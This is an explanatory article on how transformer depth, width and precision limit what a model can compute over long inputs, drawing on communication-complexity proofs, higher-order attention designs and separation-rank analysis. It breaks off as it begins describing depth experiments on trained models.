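# How Depth Limits What Transformers Can Compute over Long Inputs

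## Layers, depth and the different meanings of "long range"

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer compares the elements of the sequence in pairs and moves information between them. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The depth of a transformer, written L, is the number of layers it applies in sequence to produce an output. Designers choose L before training, and it usually stays the same whether the input is a sentence or a book. Researchers study which tasks a given number of layers can do, and how that changes as the input grows.

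*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. The leading models of the time were recurrent networks, which read a text one element at a time and update a running summary, so a longer text requires more sequential steps. A transformer processes all positions at once, which suits parallel hardware, and its only sequential steps are its layers.

### The parts of a transformer

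The input first becomes a list of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model also adds a code for each token's position.

Each layer has two parts, and self-attention comes first. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To update position i, the layer takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j. The better the two match, the higher the score. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

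$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The output is nearly a copy of a single value if one score is far above the rest, and a plain average of the values if all the scores are equal.

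A layer runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices. These are its H heads, and they can fetch different things from different places. The original model had eight heads of 64 coordinates each, for a width of 512. If the model stores each number with p bits of precision, then Hdp, the representation size, is roughly the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to one position. (That count lets every head return d coordinates, as theorists often do. Practical models usually split the width among the heads.)

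The other part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. It can do a good deal of computing on what is already at a position, but only attention moves information between positions. Theorists therefore count attention layers and make generous assumptions about what the feed-forward network can compute.

Both parts add their output to the vector already at the position instead of replacing it. This is called the residual connection, and it makes each layer's output available to the layers above. After the last layer, a language model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token. One run through the layers is called a single pass.

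In a Transformer encoder, every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. The original Transformer, built for translation, had one stack of each kind. The prominent language models are decoders, which Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, explain by saying that training a decoder to predict the next token suits text generation and makes it more efficient.

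The original transformer stacks had six layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 96 (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020, *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*). Depth has not risen much since. The larger version of the Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Most of the large open models from autumn 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have between about 40 and 93 layers, and many of them accept 1,048,576 tokens. A few add depth without adding weights by running some layers twice. GLM-5.4, for example, has 78 distinct layers but applies 106 in a pass, so its depth is 106.

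### What "long range" can mean

Vaswani and colleagues compared designs by the longest path that a signal must travel between two positions. In a transformer with full attention, this path is one layer, whatever the input length n, so distance alone cannot use up the layers. A model can still run out of layers if it has to combine too many tokens or perform too many steps that each depend on the one before. People often describe the difficulty of long inputs as one of distance, such as connecting page 1 with page 300. This description suits recurrent networks, because their path grows in proportion to n.

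A small example keeps these apart. Take eight facts in scrambled order:

> D points to G. A points to F. H points to B. F points to C. B points to A. C points to H. G points to E. E points to D.

The task is to start at A, follow the pointers k times, and report the endpoint. One hop leads to F, two hops to C, and four hops to B.

Suppose someone inserts ten thousand facts about other names between "A points to F" and "F points to C", so that the two facts are tens of thousands of tokens apart. The answers stay the same, and the attention formula has no term that penalizes distance. The longer list may still cause trouble, because there are more wrong keys to tell from the right one, but it doesn't require more steps.

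Writing the answer as a sum makes it easy to see how many tokens are combined. For one hop, the sum has one term for each fact "X points to Y", and the term yields Y if X is the starting name, A, and nothing otherwise. Each term therefore involves three names: A, X and Y. For two hops, there is one term for each pair of facts, because the Y of one must match the X of the other. Each of these terms involves five names, and for four hops each involves nine. A longer list adds more terms but does not make any of them bigger. Interaction order is the size of the largest term that cannot be split into smaller ones.

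Dependent steps must be done in order. The fact "F points to C" can't be identified as relevant until the lookup of A has returned F. Four hops therefore take a chain of four lookups, where each one after the first needs the previous result.

In the pointer question, the number of tokens combined and the number of dependent steps rise together, which is one reason people confuse them. A different question about the same list separates them: is the number of facts that point backwards in the alphabet odd or even? (There are five, so it is odd.) Reversing any one fact always flips the answer, so the answer depends on all eight. But no lookup depends on the result of another, so each fact can be counted on its own.

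| Task | Span of the list, in tokens | Names combined in one term | Lookups in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 facts, one hop | about 40 | 3 | 1 |
| 10,000 facts, one hop | about 50,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 facts, four hops | about 40 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 facts, odd or even | about 40 | 16 | 0 |

The number of layers can differ from the number of hops. Even a single hop takes two layers in a small model if X and Y are separate tokens. The question's query can match the key at token A, but the vector there contains no information about F. One layer must copy A to the position of F so that the next can find F by searching for A. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model needs a representation size proportional to n for this kind of lookup, while a two-layer model needs one that grows only logarithmically with n. Hampe,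 Strobl and colleagues (2025) show in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* that one small layer is enough if each pair sits in a single position.

With more hops, a transformer can also use fewer layers than hops. An encoder can extend all eight facts at the same time. In one layer, the position that holds A's fact fetches C from F's fact, while the position that holds C's fact fetches B from H's fact. In the next layer, A's position fetches B, which is four hops from A, from C's position, so each layer doubles the number of hops covered. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, use this method for a related task in which each hop leads back to an earlier place in the text. For that task, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers suffice for k hops, which means two layers for one hop, three for two and four for four.

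That task suits a decoder because every hop leads to an earlier position. In the scrambled list, "F points to C" comes after "A points to F", so a causal mask stops A's position from reading it. Whether a decoder can still save layers depends on the order of the facts. Chen and colleagues construct a task that applies L functions in turn, with the functions listed in the least helpful order. An encoder can do this with about log L layers and a small representation size, but a decoder with L layers needs a representation size that grows as a power of n.

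Tests on real models show the difference between a longer list and a longer chain. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models a network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of links and had them answer without intermediate text. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models named a direct neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two hops away only 9–40% of the time, even though the lists were not longer. The two-hop question required more than following pointers, however, because a node has about three neighbours on average and the models had to exclude anything reachable in one hop. When the facts formed plain chains, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops.

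### Expressible and learnable

A task is expressible for a given kind of transformer if some setting of the weights performs it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. Most theorems about depth concern expressibility. They are more useful for ruling tasks out, because training can't find a setting that doesn't exist, while a proof that one exists doesn't show that training will find it.

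The odd-or-even question is the standard example. A transformer with a few layers can express it for strings of zeros and ones, but according to Hampe and colleagues, training has so far succeeded only with carefully designed multi-stage curricula. The pointer question is easier to learn. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers only on chained lookups, and the models learned about as many hops as the formula allows for their depth. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) also reports that models can learn several hops in a single pass, but only with a great deal of training data.

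Training on ordinary text seems to be much less effective. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that takes two hops. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their slight advantage. In theory, a few layers are enough for two hops, so too little depth is an unlikely explanation. We therefore can't conclude from a trained model's failure alone that the task needed more layers than the model had.

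### "For every length" and "up to a given length"

Theorems about depth usually let n grow without limit while L stays fixed, even though every real model has a maximum input length. This matches how people use the models, since the number of weights does not depend on n and the same layers have to handle both a hundred tokens and a million. It is also needed because almost nothing is impossible at any single length. There are only finitely many inputs of a thousand tokens, and a large enough network could in effect store the answer to each. Hampe and colleagues cite a proof that even one attention layer can approximate any function, generally at a size exponential in n. A meaningful limit therefore has to describe how fast the model must grow as its input does.

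| Tokens (n) | Logarithmic (log₂ n) | Polynomial (for example n²) | Exponential (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | about 1.1 trillion | a number with 315,653 digits |

Logarithmic growth adds a fixed amount each time the input doubles. Polynomial growth multiplies by a fixed factor at each doubling, so n² quadruples. Polynomial growth can be slow when the power is a fraction. For example, the square root of n rises only from about 3 to 1,024 between the top and bottom rows. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor with every added token, so it soon exceeds what any hardware can handle.

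A claim "for every length" means that one transformer, with fixed weights and depth, gives the right answer on inputs of any length. Denying it means saying that every such transformer fails at some length, without necessarily specifying which. That length could be beyond any input that anyone will use. A claim "up to a given length" means that for each limit N, some transformer is right on all inputs of at most N tokens, though a larger N may require a different, deeper transformer.

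*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one pass over the input. Under a standard conjecture about TC0 (the problems solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size), no transformer of fixed depth can recognize all of these patterns at every length. But 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for inputs of up to n tokens. This formula guarantees that 32 layers can handle any regular language up to 64 tokens, though a better construction might handle longer inputs with the same number of layers.

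## What one attention layer can compute: comparisons between pairs of tokens

The limits of depth are easiest to prove for a single layer. If $x_i$ is the vector at position i, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, then the score between positions i and j is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q\,x_i)\cdot(W_K\,x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This formula involves only two tokens. The layer's output is $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j$ divided by $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$, and every term in either sum involves position i and one other position. A third token can change the denominator, but that scales all the weights at position i by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

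In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) study a simplified layer without softmax, whose output is exactly a sum over pairs of tokens. They prove that one such layer can represent any sum of pairwise effects if its width is at least the vocabulary size, and that a smaller width is not enough in general. In one experiment, discs move across a grid, and each disc loses a point for every other disc it will hit. The total is a sum over pairs, like the layer's output. After training on groups of 20 discs, the model predicted the totals for groups of 2 to 40 with an error of around 10⁻⁷.

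One layer's final answer can still depend on far more than two tokens. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. A head that weights every position equally returns the share of ones in the string. If the numbers are precise enough, a feed-forward network that can compute any function can turn that share into "odd" or "even". One small layer can produce this answer, which depends on all n tokens, because a single average contains all the information the network needs. A layer fails when the answer requires more information than its averages can hold.

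### How many bits reach one position

The proofs use communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to answer a question when each of them has only part of the input. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the weights of a one-layer model. Alice has some of the tokens and Bob has the rest. Bob wants the output at a position whose token they both know. For each head, they can do the following:

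1. Alice computes her tokens' share of the numerator, $A=\sum e^{s_{ij}}v_j$, and of the denominator, $Z_A=\sum e^{s_{ij}}$.
2. She sends both to Bob. A is a list of d numbers and $Z_A$ is one number, so at p bits each the message takes (d + 1)p bits.
3. Bob computes B and $Z_B$ from his own tokens in the same way. The ratio $(A+B)/(Z_A+Z_B)$ is the head's output.

Once Bob has the outputs of all H heads, he runs the feed-forward network and reads off the answer. Alice has sent him H(d + 1)p bits, or roughly Hdp, no matter how many tokens she has. The argument puts no limit on Bob's own computation, so a more powerful feed-forward network makes no difference. If a task requires a longer message, no layer of that size can do it.

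The raw sums can be enormous, so rounding needs care. In their short proof about induction heads, Sanford and colleagues have Alice send the ratio $A/Z_A$ and the logarithm of $Z_A$ instead, each rounded to 3p bits. Bob's result is then off by at most $2^{-p}$. The message is a few times longer, but its length is still independent of n.

In the induction heads task, the model takes the last token, finds its most recent earlier occurrence, and outputs the token that came next. The proof that one layer needs a size proportional to n starts from a simple game. Alice has k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits, followed by a question mark. Bob's tokens are all 0, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third,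 the sequence is

> 0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

The correct output at the final question mark is Bob's bit, 1. A small layer that did this task would let Alice answer Bob with a short message. There are 2ᵏ strings of k bits, so if her message is shorter than k bits, two different strings must produce the same message. Bob will get a wrong answer for one of them if he asks about a place where they differ. Hdp must therefore grow in proportion to k, and so to n, even though the task uses only three symbols.

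The query is also limited in size. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task in which every token lists q positions and the model must average the data stored there. One head can approximate this average well if d grows roughly as q log n. It can't if dp is below a constant times q, because a query that short can't specify the list.

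### Matching pairs and triples

The same paper contrasts two tasks on a list of whole numbers. In pair matching, the model must decide for each number $x_i$ whether the list contains an $x_j$ such that $x_i+x_j$ is a multiple of a fixed number $M$. In triple matching, it must decide whether the list contains two other numbers, $x_j$ and $x_k$, such that $x_i+x_j+x_k$ is a multiple of $M$.

Pair matching takes one head with d = 3 and a precision of about log M bits, where M may be as large as any fixed power of n. The construction places each number on a clock face with M hours, at the angle $\theta_i=2\pi x_i/M$. The query contains the cosine and sine of this angle, multiplied by a large constant c, and the key contains the cosine and the negative of the sine. Their dot product is

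$$c\,(\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j-\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j)=c\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(x_i+x_j)}{M}\right)$$

This score reaches its maximum, c, exactly when $x_i+x_j$ is a multiple of M. The third coordinate gives an extra blank token the same score, c, for every query. Real tokens have the value 1 and the blank has the value 0. If nothing matches, nearly all the weight goes to the blank and the output is close to 0. If there is a match, at least about half the weight goes to real tokens, so the output is at least about 1/2. The feed-forward network only has to distinguish these two cases.

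Triple matching is far more expensive. Sanford and colleagues prove that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for large enough n and any M ≥ n + 1, no one-layer transformer does the task if

$$Hdp\le \frac{c\,n}{\log\log n}$$

The double logarithm grows so slowly (in base 2 it is about 4.3 for a million tokens) that the required size is almost proportional to n.

The proof uses a problem known as set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a list of (n − 1)/2 yes-or-no answers and want to know whether they both said yes to the same question. No method can always settle this with fewer bits than the list has entries. To turn it into triple matching, they number the questions from 2 and make the first token 0. For question i, Alice writes the number i if her answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Bob writes M − i for yes and 1 for no. With M = 100 and three questions, the sequence might be

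> 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 1, 96

Alice said yes to questions 2 and 4, and Bob only to question 4. Their shared yes gives the triple 0 + 4 + 96 = 100, and the first token belongs to a matching triple only when they share a yes. A small layer that detected such triples would therefore let them determine whether they share a yes using fewer bits than the task requires. The difficulty is in the scores, since the score between the first token and Alice's 4 is the same whether or not Bob's part contains 96.

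Two layers can handle these inputs. The first uses pair matching to find 4 and 96, and the second checks whether any position found a match. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that small models with several layers still cannot solve unrestricted triple matching, which a later section discusses. Hints about where the matching numbers are make the task easier. If the two other numbers are always next to each other, two layers with d = 3 are enough, because the first layer can add up each neighbouring pair. If all three lie within K positions of one another, one layer with a width of about K log n is enough. Sanford and colleagues suspect that triples in ordinary language, such as a subject, verb and object, come with hints like these, and that the version without hints is rare in practice.

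Matching more than three numbers doesn't get easier. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention*, extend the n/log log n bound to groups of any fixed size k ≥ 3, though they note that the bound doesn't rule anything out at n = 12, the length used in their experiments. They also conclude that a small layer can't multiply k chosen bits that are each +1 or −1. But a small layer should be enough for this task, because a head can average the chosen bits and the feed-forward network can compute their product from the average, as in the odd-or-even question.

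### Composing two functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which is closer to what language models do than the artificial task of triple matching. For example, a prompt might state that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, and then ask for the birthday of Frédéric's father. Answering takes two hops, from Frédéric to his father and from his father to the birthday.

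Let m be the number of entries in each function, for example m people with a mother each, and m mothers with a profession each. The prompt lists all 2m facts and asks for the profession of John's mother, and the model must answer at the position of "John". The theorem states that one layer can't always answer correctly if

$$H(d+1)p< m\log_2 m$$

The proof involves three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace may send as much as she likes, so she tells him that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so she has to send a message that works for every possible mother. There are $m^m$ ways to assign m professions to m mothers, and distinguishing these assignments takes $m\log_2 m$ bits. A layer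 delivers only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part of the prompt.

If the shortfall is $R=m\log_2 m-H(d+1)p$ bits, the layer gives a wrong answer on at least a fraction $R/(3m\log_2 m)$ of randomly chosen functions and questions. This lower bound is zero when $R=0$ and approaches one third as $m$ grows.

Unlike the bounds with unspecified constants, this one yields a number for a real model. The largest GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, split into 96 heads that return 128 coordinates each. If it stores numbers with 16 bits, one layer delivers

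$$96\times(128+1)\times16=198{,}144\ \text{bits}$$

The quantity $m\log_2 m$ passes this at m ≈ 14,350. With twice as many people, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. Assuming 8 bits of precision instead would lower the threshold to about 7,700 people, and assuming 32 bits would raise it to about 26,900.

A prompt with 14,350 people contains 28,700 facts. At five tokens per fact, it would have over 140,000 tokens, while GPT-3 accepted 2,048. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any computation on prompts short enough for GPT-3, even by a single one of its 96 layers. Models that accept a million tokens can fit such a prompt, but they have dozens of layers, and the proof covers only one.

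Real layers probably fail much earlier than the bound guarantees. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof lets Faye encode her facts however she likes, whereas an attention head can only send weighted sums. They also observe that the second function isn't essential. The same bound applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?" if the answer must appear at the last token, because that token is a question mark and its vector doesn't contain Einstein's name before the first layer.

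### Choosing the next node in a graph

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) uses the argument to derive a bound for searching a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Depth-first search moves from the current node to an unvisited child, where a child is a node that one of the current node's edges points to. When no unvisited child remains, it steps back to the node it came from. The paper isolates the smallest part of this procedure. The prompt lists E edges, each as a source, a target and a separator, and then names a node with exactly one outgoing edge. The model must output that node's child.

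They prove that one layer needs Hdp to grow at least in proportion to E. A graph with V nodes can have about V² edges, so Hdp must grow as V² in the worst case. The proof adapts the game with Alice's bits. Alice hides a bit in the choice of each edge's target, and Bob marks the edge he wants by changing its source. The result doesn't depend on softmax, since it holds for any function that turns a single score into a weight.

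With two layers, a representation size of about V log V is enough for the whole search, not just for choosing one child. For V = 1,000 nodes, V² is a million and V log₂ V is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The first layer copies each edge's source to the position of its target. In the second layer, one head adds up the targets of all edges that leave the current node and subtracts the nodes already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the model steps back only if no unvisited child remains. On each pass, the model reads the moves it has written so far and writes the next one.

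The saving is in width and precision. Ma and Sojoudi claim no advantage in the number of weights or in running time, and both versions still have to read the full list of edges. The two-layer size is close to the minimum, because any model that does the search exactly has to distinguish 2ⱽ sets of visited nodes, which takes V bits. If the first layer is fixed and the training searches are carefully designed, gradient training provably finds a second layer that works on new graphs. More layers let the model look further ahead before each move, which a later section covers.

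### Scoring three tokens at once

Instead of adding a layer, a designer can let each score depend on three tokens. In 2-simplicial attention, every token has two keys, k and k′, and two values, v and v′. The score for position i with positions j and l, and the output, are

$$s_{ijl}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{a=1}^{d} q_i[a]\,k_j[a]\,k'_l[a],\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j,l}\alpha_{ijl}\,(v_j\odot v'_l)$$

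Here the index a runs over the coordinates, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the weights α come from a softmax over all pairs (j, l). Sanford and colleagues show that a single head of this general kind can do triple matching with d = 5, using the clock construction with three angles. The communication argument no longer rules this out, because some terms now combine one of Alice's tokens with one of Bob's, so she can't compute her share of the sums alone.

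The drawback is that each of the n positions requires scores for n² pairs, so the computation grows as n³. For 2,048 tokens, that means 8.6 billion scores per head, instead of the 4.2 million in standard attention.

HyperAttention, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose, is more general. In its simplest three-token form, the score is

$$s_{ijl}=\sum_{a,b,c} C_{abc}\,x_i[a]\,x_j[b]\,x_l[c]$$

with a learned coefficient for every combination of three coordinates. Without further shortcuts it also costs n³. They trained small language models with one layer, one head and a window of 256 tokens, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is still undecided. Ordinary attention reached 62.28 and HyperAttention 51.26, with the same number of parameters but much more computation. A version with slightly more parameters reached 48.50. In a separate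 test, an ordinary model with three layers, three heads and a window of 1,024 tokens reached 28.70. The longer window and extra heads also helped, so the two tests can't show how much of that came from depth.

Most other work tries to cut the cost. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, restrict each position to a window of 512 tokens for one set of keys and 32 for the other. The cost is then proportional to n, and it equals that of ordinary attention at about 48,000 tokens. They report that, for the same amount of training text, models with this attention do better at mathematics, coding and reasoning than ordinary models of similar size, and that the gap widens with size. But the windows exclude triples that are spread across a long input, which are the ones that the theorem about triple matching is about. (Roy and colleagues also write that ordinary attention needs exponentially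 many layers for triple matching. The theorem they cite covers only one layer, and the extension to several is a conjecture.)

*Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (Das, Gupta and Gupta, 2026) attends to all earlier tokens and reduces the computation to order n². It first multiplies the query by one of the keys, coordinate by coordinate, which turns the three-token score into an ordinary dot product with the other key. It then approximates the exponential of that dot product with 128 random features. This lets the model keep a fixed-size running summary for one set of keys while going through the other set token by token.

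But the shortcut brings back the communication limit. Alice and Bob could exchange their shares of the summary, and then each could finish their own part of the sum. Their messages would be over a hundred times longer than for an ordinary head of the same width, but the length would still not depend on n. A single linearized layer of fixed size must therefore also fail at triple matching once the input is long enough.

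To test the method, Das and colleagues replaced the six softmax layers of a 24-layer model and trained both versions on the same 15 billion tokens:

| Measure (lower is better) | Original model | With three-token scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 40 | 38 |
| WikiText perplexity | 30 | 28.5 |

The gains are small, and they come from one model size and one random seed. The new layers also use about 33,000 operations per pair of tokens, compared with 256 for an ordinary head with 64 coordinates.

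Two other designs combine comparisons between pairs of tokens with comparisons among larger groups. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (Amiraslani and Gao, 2026) adds three-token scores inside local windows to ordinary attention. The combined model matched or beat versions that used only one of the two on odd-or-even questions, triple matching and a set of protein benchmarks. Its advantage was clearest when the task involved more than three tokens at once. *Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a general family of such mechanisms. One member of the family composes any fixed number of functions and can be computed exactly in time proportional to n², so function composition doesn't require n³ time.

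## How stacking layers raises the number of tokens combined, and how width limits it

Transformers usually combine more than two tokens by stacking ordinary layers, which takes far less computation than scoring three tokens at once. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions. When the second layer compares two of these vectors, it in effect compares two groups of tokens, so the interaction order grows with depth. Researchers have calculated this growth exactly for two simplified networks. The growth has a different cause in each network, and both causes are present in a real transformer.

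### Two ways to reach higher orders

Levine and colleagues analyse attention layers without softmax, activation functions or normalization. The weight of each value is then simply the score, and a single head computes

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big((W_Q\,x_i)\cdot(W_K\,x_j)\big)\,W_V\,x_j$$

The layer uses its input in the query, the key and the value, so every term in its output is a product of three input numbers. The second layer multiplies three of these outputs together, which gives products of nine input numbers, and $L$ layers give products of $3^L$.

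A small case shows how many positions such a product combines. Suppose each token is a single number and every weight equals 1. The first layer then gives

$$y_i=\sum_j x_i\,x_j\,x_j=x_i\,S,\qquad S=\sum_j x_j^2$$

The second layer does the same to the y's:

$$z_i=y_i\sum_j y_j^2=(x_i\,S)\Big(S^2\sum_j x_j^2\Big)=x_i\,S^4=\sum_{j_1,j_2,j_3,j_4}x_i\,x_{j_1}^2x_{j_2}^2x_{j_3}^2x_{j_4}^2$$

The four sums run over the positions independently, so one term can combine position i with four others. A third layer gives $x_iS^{13}$. Each layer triples the number of summed positions and adds one for its own sum, so L layers combine $(3^L-1)/2$ summed positions, which is 1, 4, 13 and 40 for one to four layers.

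Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, get higher orders from a different source. In their network, the weight that position i gives to position j is a learned number $A_{ij}$, which stays the same whatever the tokens are. Stacking such layers can't raise the order, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The network therefore squares every number between one layer and the next. With one number per token and a residual connection, two layers compute

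$$y_i=\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\Big[x_j+\Big(\sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\,x_k\Big)^2\Big]$$

Multiplying out the square gives products of two tokens. The network predicts a hidden token at position i, so each product describes an interaction among three tokens, counting the hidden one. Every further squaring doubles the number of visible tokens in a product, and L layers reach an order of up to $2^{L-1}+1$. (In training, these networks learn the low orders first, which a later section describes.)

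| Layers | Summed positions in one term (Levine and colleagues) | Highest order (Rende and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 9 |
| 12 | 265,720 | 2,049 |
| 21 | about 5.2 billion | 1,048,577 |

By either count, 21 layers can combine more than a million tokens in one term. Most large open models have at least 40 layers, so they can combine more tokens in one term than they need to.

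Stacking layers gives much less control over the coefficient of each term. A list of 1,000 tokens contains about 8.25 trillion different groups of five, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or one for every 47 groups. In the extreme case of the network with one number per token, the output after three layers, $x_iS^{13}$, expands into $n^{13}$ terms, but changing the weights only multiplies the whole sum by a constant.

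### Separation rank

Levine and colleagues measure this freedom with the separation rank. They divide the input into two halves, A and B, and write the model's function as a sum of products, each a function of A times a function of B. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed.

Let A contain the numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let B contain $b_1$ and $b_2$. The function $(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)$ expands into four terms, but it is a single product, so its rank is 1. The function $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$ has only two terms and a rank of 2. A small table of its values shows why one product isn't enough:

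| | B = (1, 0) | B = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| A = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If the function were a single product, one row would be a multiple of the other, and here neither is.

The rank can be large even for simple functions. Suppose each half contains ten bits and the function is 1 if the halves match and 0 if they differ. Its table has 1,024 rows, each with a single 1 in a different column. No row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 1,024.

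One layer of the simplified network has a rank of at most d + H when the heads split the width among them. In the communication argument, Alice would also have to send d + H numbers, because each of the H heads needs d/H coordinates and one denominator. With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and its 96 heads, the limit is 12,384. Matching two 14-bit halves has a rank of 16,384, so one simplified layer of that size can't compute it exactly.

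The rank is the same however the positions are divided into two equal halves. Separating the beginning of a text from its end gives the same rank as separating the odd positions from the even ones, which agrees with the earlier point that distance alone doesn't require a transformer to have more layers. Convolutional networks, by contrast, combine neighbouring positions first, so they have a high rank for the odd-even split and a low one for the beginning-end split.

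### Where width stops the growth

Levine and colleagues prove two theorems about the rank, which hold for almost every setting of the weights. (If someone chose the weights at random, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero.) If L is less than $\log_3 d$, then

$$\left(\frac{d-H}{2\cdot3^{L-2}}\right)^{3^{L-2}}\le\ \text{rank}\ \le(d+H)^{(3^L-1)/2}$$

The upper limit on the rank is the limit for one layer, raised to the number of summed positions. The depth L appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the limit grows double-exponentially with depth. The width d appears only in the base, so widening the network raises the rank much more slowly than deepening it does.

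A network with three layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads has a rank of at least $(1008/6)^3=168^3$, or 4,741,632. A single layer with 16 heads would need a width of about 4.7 million to match that rank.

This growth ends when L passes $\log_3 d$. Leaving out correction terms, the rank then satisfies

$$\tfrac12\,dL\ \le\ \log_3(\text{rank})\ \le\ 2\,dL$$

Doubling the depth now has about the same effect on this logarithm as doubling the width.

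The example with one number per token shows why the growth slows. Split S into the part from each half, $S=S_A+S_B$. The three-layer output then contains

$$(S_A+S_B)^{13}=\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{13}{k}S_A^{\,k}\,S_B^{\,13-k}$$

This is a sum of 14 products, so the rank is only 14, even though each term can combine 13 summed positions. For L layers the rank is $(3^L+1)/2$, so its base-3 logarithm grows by about one with each layer instead of tripling. A network with d numbers per token can form more varied products, because each coordinate can appear a different number of times. The logarithm then grows by an amount proportional to d with each layer.

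Beyond the threshold, a shallower network can overtake a deeper one in rank if it is wider by a polynomial factor. Levine and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that it could also reproduce the deeper network's function exactly. A layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, so doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it. If anything, the formula slightly favours depth at a fixed number of weights, so the theorem doesn't show that layers past the threshold waste weights.

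The threshold is low for real models. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but its width of 12,288 puts the threshold, $\log_3 d$, at about 8.6. The analysis removes some parts of a real transformer, so whether the threshold applies to one depends on how much those parts matter. Levine and colleagues prove that residual connections hardly change the upper limits. To justify removing softmax, they cite experiments in which models without it did about as well.

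More recent evidence suggests that softmax matters a great deal. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models a set of labelled examples and a new item to label. In the easy version, the model had to copy the label of the nearest example. One softmax layer solved this, while models with raw scores kept improving with more layers. In the hard version, the answer was the average label of the two nearest examples. Models with raw scores stopped improving after one or two layers, but with softmax the reducible part of the error kept falling roughly as 1/L. Removing softmax can therefore make depth look more or less useful than it is, depending on the task.

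### Testing the threshold on trained models

Levine and colleagues tested their prediction on decoders with all the usual parts, including softmax. They trained models with 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 layers on Wikipedia, books and web pages. The models had between 1 million and 600 million parameters.

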